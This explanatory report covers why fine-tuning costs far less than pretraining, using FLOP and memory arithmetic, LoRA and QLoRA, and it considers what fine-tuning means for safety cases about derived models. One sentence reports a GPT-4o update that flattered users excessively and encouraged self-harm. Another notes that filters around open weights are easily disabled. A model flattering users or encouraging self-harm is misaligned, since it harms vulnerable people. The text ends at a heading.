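# Why fine-tuning can be cheaper than training from scratch, and what this changes for the safety assurance of derived models

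## What are fine-tuning, derived models and safety assurance?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on its own records so that it drafts letters in the house style, and a software firm might fine-tune the same model on its own code. Neither pays for the original training, which is most of the expense. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, based on a 2023 survey of fine-tuning techniques.

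A derived model is a model that someone makes by modifying the weights of an original model or by adding trained weights to it. The organisation that trained the original is the original developer, and whoever changes it is the modifier, or "downstream modifier" in EU guidance. Williams and colleagues prefer "downstream developer" and use it more broadly, to include people who only build software around a model without changing its weights. Derived models matter for safety because original developers usually test their models before release, and modifiers change them afterwards.

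### One training step

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Small models have about a billion parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the formula again.

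Training adjusts the parameters in a very large number of small steps so that these probabilities fit the example text better. Each step works as follows.

1. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and compares the predictions with the tokens that actually come next. The comparison yields one number, the loss. For a single token the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token: about 1.61 if *p* was 0.2, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if the model was certain and right.
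2. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the loss through the formula and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly.
3. The list of these rates of change, one for every parameter in training, is the gradient.
4. The optimiser, a rule for using the gradient, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest rule is *new value = old value − learning rate × gradient*, where the learning rate is a small number that the trainer chooses.

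For example, a model with a single parameter *w* might predict *w* × *x*. If *w* = 3 and *x* = 2, the forward pass gives 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the optimiser changes *w* to 3.16. The prediction becomes 6.32 and the loss falls to about 13.5.

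Each multiplication or addition in such a calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOPs in a training run measures how much computation the run took, and for a large model that number has more than twenty digits. Chip makers quote operations per second, which measures speed.

The step looks much the same in commercial practice. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* documentation describes one function, "forward_backward", that computes gradients and another, "optim_step", that updates the parameters. The optimiser is Adam, a common refinement of the simple rule above that also uses earlier gradients to size each step.

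### Who trains what, and when

The original developer begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model gains most of its core knowledge at this stage. The resulting base model can continue a text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

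After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, in a stage called post-training. Instruction training teaches the model to answer requests, and safety training teaches it to decline harmful ones. Some developers now add a mid-training stage, which *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) places between pretraining and post-training in both computation and data. The boundaries between stages are conventional, since the training step is the same throughout.

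Post-training relies mainly on two methods, which modifiers also use. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects requests paired with good answers, and each update makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a way to judge answers but no worked examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the two methods, notes that it often requires a long search through poor attempts.

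A modifier who fine-tunes a released model therefore does nothing technically new. However, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, and the modifier's training comes after the last of those tests. Williams and colleagues also point out that the modifier may know only part of how the original model was developed, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every change others will make.

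### What a modifier needs, and what comes out

Besides data, a modifier needs access to the model's weights. Open-weight models give direct access, since anyone can download, run and modify their weights. Access can also be indirect, through hosted fine-tuning, where a provider trains the model for its customers.

A single model can be available both ways. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing models. At the same time, it opened the model for fine-tuning on its own hosted service, as reported in Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Customers of the service, called Tinker, write a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its processors. According to the documentation for Thinking Machines'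 *Tinker*, customers can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere.

Other hosted services keep the weights in house, so customers depend on the provider's plans. The provider can switch off a hosted model, but not a copy that a customer has downloaded. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1, for example, will stop on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1.

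Derived models come in several forms. The documentation page Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four.

| Kind of derived model | What the modifier does | What the modifier ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | Continues training with every parameter free to change | A complete new set of weights, as large as the original |
| Adapter | Freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, for instance with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | A small file that works only together with the original model |
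| Merged | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them | A complete set of weights with several parents |
| Quantised | Stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16 | A smaller file with slightly rounded weights, often without any new training |

A modifier can combine these forms, and may well train an adapter and then quantise the result. Hugging Face uses "base model" for the model that a derived model was made from, even if it has already had instruction and safety training. Elsewhere, the term usually means a model that has had only pretraining.

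### A clinic and its evidence

Suppose a clinic wants software to summarise patient notes. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand of its own notes paired with summaries its doctors wrote, and runs the result on a computer in the building.

The clinic has practical reasons to work this way. Small models can do the job poorly before fine-tuning. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on discharge summaries, and they scored on average between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale that rewards word overlap with a doctor's version and penalises unsuitable length. Overlap is a crude measure of clinical quality, but scores that low are discouraging. Fine-tuning can close such gaps, at least on narrow tasks. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model fine-tuned to extract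 facts from radiology reports matched a leading hosted model, and the work fitted on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Patient data stayed inside the institution, and the model did not change unless the institution changed it.

A Swiss hospital has carried out something close to the imagined project. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B separately for three kinds of hospital stay, using between 1,028 and 1,920 past cases for each. They ran it, quantised to 4 bits, on two graphics cards inside the hospital. Nine physicians then rated notes from several models without knowing which model had written which. The fine-tuned model scored highest, with a median of 33 out of 45, against 28 for the same model with instructions alone. The unmodified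 model reached 32 when the prompt included four sample notes, so fine-tuning scored only slightly better than good prompting, and the physicians agreed poorly with one another. In a separate test, four outside doctors correctly distinguished the fine-tuned model's notes from human ones 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

All of these tests measure the quality of the notes. They do not show how often the model invents a diagnosis, because Burn and colleagues relied on the physicians' ratings and did not count such errors systematically. They also do not check whether the model could be made to reveal one patient's details in a note about another. A hospital needs to know both before putting such a model into daily use.

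Safety assurance is the work of supplying evidence and argument that a particular model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its most formal product is the safety case, a document that Britain's nuclear industry introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the clinic, the objective might be that summaries mislead doctors about drugs or allergies no more often than handwritten ones do. The scope might be notes from one ward, with a physician reading every summary before it enters the record. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would explain why those tests are enough.

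The clinic cannot produce all of this evidence itself. It can ask its doctors to mark summaries. It probably cannot repeat the original developer's work, and so it would like to rely on what the developer has published. Hugging Face asks for a "model card" with each model, a page that describes the intended uses, the limitations and biases, the training data and the evaluation results. A careful developer may also have measured:

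- how often the model states things that its source text does not support;
- whether it performs worse for some groups of patients than for others;
- its harmful-response rate, the share of test requests to which it gives an answer judged harmful;
- whether it repeats personal data from its training text;
- how much it knows about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons.

These results all describe the original weights, but the clinic runs different ones. To treat them as evidence about its own model, the clinic has to assume that fine-tuning did not disturb whatever each test measured. That assumption is more believable for some results than for others. A few thousand patient notes are unlikely to teach a model much about biological weapons, so the result on biological weapons may carry over fairly well. The result on personal data does not, because the developer checked whether the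 model repeats text from the developer's training data, and the clinic has since trained it on confidential records. The harmful-response rate is harder to judge, because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that safety training adjusted.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Some of the evidence may not apply even before the clinic trains anything, because the developer may have tested more than the clinic received. A model is a set of weights and the formula that uses them. A system is the working product built around a model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with an interface, web access and content processing. Safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harmful use, exist at both levels. Safety training puts some into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate software or procedures, such as filters that block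 harmful requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and checks on who the customer is.

The second sort can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, whereas organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of Fable would therefore be a poor guide to what the model can do without those safeguards.

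A download of a model's weights includes only the safeguards built into those weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who holds the weights can run them without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling such tools trivial. The clinic doesn't want to disable anything, but it still has to set up its own protections around the model, and running the model on site is only part of that. University Hospital Bonn runs open-weight models on its own hardware as a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which describes the service, warns that patient data can still leak through software flaws, misconfiguration or a compromised component.

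A provider that hosts a model can also repair it after release. When outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. The original developer of the clinic's model cannot change the clinic's copy either. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, the clinic has to download it, fine-tune it again and repeat its own tests, because the earlier results come from a model it no longer runs.

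## How much computation does fine-tuning save, and when does it save little?

If the clinic has to fine-tune its model again, the computation will be the least of its worries. A short job on a small model takes one processor about half an hour, while the original training of such a model takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours or more. A simple rule gives the approximate size of both:

*training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

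*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the six comes from. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. The backward pass takes the other four because it produces two sets of derivatives, each requiring about as much computation as the forward pass. One set is the gradient. The other shows how the loss changes with each intermediate result, which the computer needs to work back to the earlier parts of the formula.

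*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the same rule, and researchers still use it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it to estimate the computation in its own training runs, counting only active parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

The rule omits most of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a model that represents each token internally with 4,096 numbers, the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implies that the omitted work equals all the other work when the text is about 49,000 tokens long. Patient notes are far shorter, so the clinic can ignore the omitted work.

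### A worked example with 8 billion parameters

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the information page for a widely used open-weight model, lists 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes this model on 5 million tokens, which is roughly 3,300 notes at 1,500 tokens each, including their summaries, and goes through the full set three times.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
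|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 15 trillion | 15 million |
| Computation (6 × 8 billion × tokens) | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Time at 400 trillion FLOP per second | 500,000 GPU-hours | 0.5 GPU-hours |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $1 million | $1 |

A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia H100. A speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second is about 40% of that chip's theoretical peak and within the range of 380 to 430 trillion in a table of Meta's training settings on the reference page *Llama 3.1*. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same price in its own estimate.

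In this example, fine-tuning takes a millionth of the computation of training from scratch, entirely because it uses fewer tokens. Even full fine-tuning, which can change all 8 billion parameters just as training from scratch does, takes little computation. LoRA reduces the computation somewhat further, but its main benefit is that it uses less memory.

Meta reports 1.46 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, almost three times the estimate in the table. That implies an average speed of about 137 trillion FLOP per second. The same calculation gives about 250 trillion for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model and 328 trillion for its 405-billion-parameter model, so the estimate fits the largest model best. Meta does not break the hours down, but interruptions, a less efficient set-up for the small model and work beyond the main run could all contribute to the gap. At 137 trillion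 FLOP per second, the clinic's job would take an hour and a half instead of half an hour, which makes no practical difference.

The conclusion also holds for a much larger model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Fine-tuning it on the same 15 million tokens would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, four times as much as for the small model. The difficulty is memory, since a trillion parameters do not fit on one processor.

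### What pretraining costs

Pretraining a capable model of moderate size costs a few million dollars. The *Olmo 3* report puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter model, from the start of training to the first evaluated version, at $2.75 million for 56 days on 1,024 H100s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for a larger model, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

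The most expensive runs cost about a hundred times as much. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest training cost in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026 that record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold. Costs rise more slowly because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. Tenfold growth since 2023 is closer to a doubling every year than to Epoch's cost trend, and the underlying estimates are uncertain. In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues predicted in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the largest models would cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027.

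These figures cover only the runs that produced a model, and developers spend several times as much on other development computation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the paper puts the share of final runs at about 23% and 12%. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but at all three companies final runs took less than half of the spending. A modifier who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of both the final run and those experiments.

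### When the saving shrinks

If pretraining takes *P* FLOP and the modifier's own training takes *F*, doing both from scratch would take *P* + *F*, so starting from an existing model saves a fraction *P* / (*P* + *F*) of the total computation. For the clinic, the saving is 99.9999%. The fraction falls as *F* grows, and *F* can be much larger than it is for the clinic.

Fine-tuning takes much more computation when it includes continued pretraining, in which the modifier goes on training the model to predict ordinary text, usually to teach it a language or a field that the original developer neglected. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI adapted an Nvidia model to eight Indian languages, with continued pretraining on about 974 billion tokens, some 65,000 times the clinic's 15 million. Training the 8-billion-parameter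 model in the example on that many tokens would take about 32,500 GPU-hours, or 6.5% of the original pretraining. Most of the saving would remain, but the bill would be about $65,000 instead of $1.

Language also affects the token count. The Nvidia model's original vocabulary split the average Malayalam word into almost five tokens. Raj and colleagues reduced this to 2.8 by adding 32,000 entries to the vocabulary, so the same text takes far less computation. A modifier who works in a poorly covered language and keeps the old vocabulary needs more computation for the same amount of text.

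Continued pretraining can also take little computation. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese by continuing their pretraining on only 784 million tokens of text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage took 103 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips. Supervised fine-tuning took 47 GPU-hours, training on pairs of better and worse answers took 14, and reinforcement learning took 441, more than all the other stages together.

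Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to write the answers that it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts three items for every token of an answer:

- 2 FLOP per parameter to generate the token;
- 2 FLOP per parameter to run a reference model over it for comparison;
- 6 FLOP per parameter for the update itself.

The increase from six FLOP to ten is modest, and the number of tokens matters far more. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports training a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt runs to 2,000 tokens, the total is 640 million tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 71 times as much as the clinic's job.

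The model also learns less per token in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. A whole answer may earn a single score, while supervised fine-tuning provides a training signal at every token of a good answer. Thinking Machines estimates that with answers of several thousand tokens, the model gets about a thousand times less information per token.

Generating text also uses the hardware inefficiently, because the model produces one token at a time and the processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reach 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, while reinforcement learning reaches at most about 20% and perhaps only a few per cent. At 10% of peak speed, the mathematics example would take about 144 GPU-hours.

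Published runs use about this much computation. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports about 288 GPU-hours for a single run on an 8-billion-parameter model, nearly 600 times the clinic's half hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would still cost less than $600. Using another model to score answers can add to this. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, therefore counts generation, updates and scoring separately, and notes that under a fixed budget a larger model leaves room for fewer answers or updates.

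### How much training now comes after pretraining

The figure of under 1% for fine-tuning dates from 2023, and fine-tuning also took little computation in most other older examples. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training computation in all three model families they examined. For some recent models, the share is much larger.

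| Model | Share of training after pretraining | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | Between about 8% and 22% | GPU-hours, calculated from reported days and processors |
| Composer 1.5 | More than half | Computation, according to Cursor |
| Composer 2 (2026) | About three quarters | Computation, according to Cursor |
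| Composer 2.5 | 85% | Computation, according to Cursor |

DeepSeek's figure is low partly because the company transferred reasoning ability from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1. The 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training do not include the computation used to make R1.

The range for Olmo reflects two periods of post-training. Its developers spent about nine days on post-training before the first release, and some jobs used only part of the cluster. They then continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at their price per GPU-hour.

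Composer, a family of programming models from the American coding-software company Cursor, shows how much computation a modifier can add to a base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training took more computation than pretraining the base model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Cursor continued pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, and then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks with every parameter free to change. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the result came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The 85% figure, from Cursor's *Composer* page, is for Composer 2.5, which starts from the same base.

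By the formula above, starting from Kimi saved Cursor about 25% of the computation for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. These figures call for some caution because Cursor gives the shares without the totals behind them. It also had a reason to stress its own contribution, since it confirmed the origin of Composer 2 only after users had found traces of Kimi in it. Even so, such models clearly take much more computation than a small adjustment to someone else's work would. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation in total.

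The leading laboratories rarely disclose how they divide computation between pretraining and later training. In the public examples, the share used after pretraining ranges from a fraction of a per cent to most of the total.

### Costs that a FLOP count leaves out

Computation may be the smallest expense in a small fine-tuning job. At ten minutes each, the clinic's 3,300 summaries would take a doctor 550 hours to write. If the clinic already has them on file, it doesn't have to pay for the writing, but someone still has to select and check them.

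Collecting good data takes a lot of work when they are scarce. Cheng and colleagues searched thirteen years of web archives for Cantonese and found 477,298 distinct documents, of which 31,505 passed their quality checks. They found no Cantonese examples of step-by-step reasoning, so they had to use machine translation.

Few developers who modify a model get the result they want from the first run. The Olmo developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and lost at least one day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to technical faults. Raj and colleagues tried to train only the new vocabulary entries of their model and keep the rest fixed. A detail of the optimiser changed the old entries anyway, and the model's score on a common-sense test fell from 71.5% to 34%, not far above guessing. They had to find the fault and repeat the stage. Their published GPU-hours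 leave out such retries, tests and discarded runs, whereas the Cantonese figures include failed attempts. Two projects that used the same amount of computation could therefore report quite different numbers.

Modifiers also cannot tell from the training loss alone which run produced the best model. Cheng and colleagues tried eight learning rates on their larger model. In their main comparison, the run with the lowest loss scored slightly worse on their benchmarks than the starting model, so they had to test the candidates to find the best one.

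A shorter training run does not reduce the work of testing. Suppose the clinic sends its model 10,000 test requests and gets answers of 500 tokens each. At 5% of the chip's peak speed, generating the answers takes about 27 minutes, almost as long as the fine-tuning. Somebody then has to judge the answers. A modifier who changes the model every week can easily afford the training, but may not be able to afford a panel of physicians to judge the answers each time.

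### Someone else has paid for the pretraining

Fine-tuning saves computation only because someone has already trained the base model. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million GPU-hours. If 10,000 modifiers split that equally, each one's share would be 146 GPU-hours, almost 300 times what the clinic's own job takes. Meta doesn't charge them for the training, and it points out that because it releases the models openly, others will not incur the energy use and emissions of training them.

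Users must still accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading the model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it need separate permission, which Meta may refuse. Meta may also end the licence of anyone who breaches its terms, and that user must then delete the model.

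## How can a large model be fine-tuned on modest hardware?

A short fine-tuning job needs little arithmetic, but it can need a lot of memory. A graphics processor works quickly only on numbers held in its own memory, which is typically 8 to 32 GB on a consumer card and 80 GB on an H100. During training, however short, that memory has to hold the whole model and several more numbers for each parameter that may change. If the clinic lets all 8 billion parameters change, its half-hour job needs 128 GB, not counting the training text. Two techniques, LoRA and quantisation, reduce this to about 6 GB.

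### Sixteen bytes for every parameter

Most of the memory goes to the optimiser. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses the two together to decide how far to move the parameter. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a processor has to store when training with Adam in "mixed precision", the usual arrangement in which most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. Each parameter takes:

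- 2 bytes for its current value in 16 bits;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of its value in 32 bits;
- 4 bytes for the average gradient;
- 4 bytes for the average squared gradient.

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so 8 billion parameters take 128 GB. The 32-bit copy accumulates small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 would give 1 again, however often the optimiser repeated it.

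*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses 16 bytes per parameter, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give the same 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Some set-ups need less memory; storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits each instead of 32, for example, saves 6 of the 16 bytes.

The count leaves out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that are needed again in the backward pass. These grow with the amount of text in each batch, so smaller batches need less memory. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and batches of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 60 GB, compared with 24 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The usual remedy is gradient checkpointing, which keeps some of the activations and recalculates the rest during the backward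 pass. In their example, it reduced activation memory to about 8 GB but increased computation by 33%.

A company can split the memory load across several processors. Two H100s have 160 GB of memory in total, and ZeRO gives each processor a share of the weights, gradients and averages instead of a full copy. The clinic has only one graphics card, so it needs a way to store less.

### Two thin matrices beside each large one

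Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. At each one, the model multiplies a list of incoming numbers, *x*, by the matrix *W* to get a list of outgoing numbers. The method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) leaves *W* as it is and trains a correction to it:

*W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 4,096 rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The modifier chooses *r*, called the rank, and *α* is a fixed scaling factor.

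With rank 1, each entry in the product of *B* and *A* is one number from *B* times one number from *A*, as in a multiplication table. If *B* is the column (1, 2, 3) and *A* is the row (4, 0, 5), the product has the rows (4, 0, 5), (8, 0, 10) and (12, 0, 15). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of *A*. A correction of rank 16 is the sum of sixteen such tables, so it can take many more forms, though still far fewer than a matrix whose entries can all change independently.

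Training then works as follows.

1. The modifier freezes the original weights and chooses which matrices to give an adapter.
2. The training software fills each *A* with small random numbers and each *B* with zeros. The correction is therefore zero, and the derived model starts out identical to the original.
3. In the forward pass, the computer calculates *Wx* and adds (*α/r*) × *B*(*Ax*). It never has to build the full-sized product of *B* and *A*.
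4. In the backward pass, it calculates gradients for *A* and *B* but not for *W*.
5. Adam updates *A* and *B*. In the first step only *B* moves, because the gradient of *A* is zero as long as *B* is zero. If both had started at zero, neither would ever move.
6. At the end, the modifier either saves *A* and *B* as a small separate file or adds the finished correction to *W*. The second option gives an ordinary full-sized model that runs as fast as the original.

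Thinking Machines explains that dividing by *r* makes the best learning rate almost the same for every rank. That rate is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that people who switch to LoRA often keep their old learning rate and wrongly conclude that the method works poorly.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, its adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 1/128 as many. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the clinic's example, has 32 layers with seven matrices in each.

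| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Original parameters in each | Trained parameters in each at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Key and value (2) | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 14,336 × 4,096 (one transposed) | 58.7 million | 294,912 |

The query, key, value and output matrices belong to attention, the part of the layer that relates tokens to one another. The three feed-forward matrices process each token separately. Adapters for all seven matrices have 1.31 million parameters per layer, or about 42 million in the whole model, which is 0.5% of the original 8 billion.

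Freezing the model saves memory because a frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes for its value, and nothing for gradients, precise copies or averages. The frozen model therefore takes 16 GB, and the 42 million trained parameters, at 16 bytes each, add 0.7 GB. The total before activations falls from 128 GB to 16.7 GB. The finished adapter, saved at 16 bits per parameter, is a file of about 84 MB.

When the rank is already low, lowering it further saves almost no memory. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, a documentation page from FinLoRA, a project on language models for finance, lists measured memory for Llama 3.1 8B, and going from rank 8 to rank 4 saved about 0.01 GB out of 30.9 GB. Rank affects memory more when it is high. Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion trained parameters at rank 256, which would take about 11 GB at 16 bytes each.

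The original LoRA paper reported a similar saving on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 1.2 TB baseline is about 7 bytes per parameter, much less than 16 bytes. The 350 GB is exactly 2 bytes per parameter, so the frozen weights accounted for practically all of the remaining memory.

### Four bits for the frozen weights

Training never changes the frozen weights, so a developer can store them less precisely. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored them in 4 bits each and trained 16-bit adapters alongside them.

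Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so QLoRA splits the weights into blocks of 64 and records the largest absolute value in each block. It then divides each weight by its block's recorded value and rounds the result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25, which rounds to about 0.246 and is later converted back to 0.0197. The levels are closer together near zero because most trained weights cluster there, in roughly a bell curve.

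Storing the largest value from each group of 64 weights in 32 bits adds half a bit per parameter. Dettmers and colleagues compressed these values too, which reduced the addition to 0.127 bits. The frozen model therefore takes about 4.13 bits per parameter, or 4.1 GB for 8 billion parameters.

The arithmetic still uses 16 bits. Whenever the computer needs a matrix, it converts the stored values back to 16 bits before multiplying. The backward pass goes through these converted weights to reach the adapters, and only the adapters change. When a long text causes a spike in memory use, QLoRA can temporarily move Adam's averages into the computer's ordinary memory.

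| Memory for 8 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 32-bit copy of trained weights | 32 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 64 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Total before activations | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 4.8 GB |

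Real jobs need somewhat more memory than the table shows. Unsloth, which makes widely used fine-tuning software, lists minimums of 22 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA and 6 GB with QLoRA. FinLoRA measured 30.9 GB with the frozen weights in 16 bits, 11.4 GB in 8 bits and 8.3 GB in 4 bits. Activations account for part of the difference, and common software also leaves the model's vocabulary tables in 16 bits. Even the higher 4-bit figure, 8.3 GB, fits on a consumer card with 12 GB.

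In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB processor. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model that size took more than 780 GB of memory. In their tests, they found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit fine-tuning.

Both methods are now routine. Li and colleagues call LoRA the de facto standard for fine-tuning that trains only a small part of a model. The original LoRA paper adapted only the query and value matrices in its GPT-3 example, but Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments now recommends adapters beside every weight matrix in the layers. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes using the 4-bit version to train a model on protein data with one ordinary graphics processor.

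Smaller models need even less. In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060, a consumer card with 8 GB of memory, using texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The baseline speed was 500 tokens per second. At that rate, the clinic's 15 million tokens would take a little over eight hours, so the job could run overnight.

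### Why LoRA still needs two thirds of the computation

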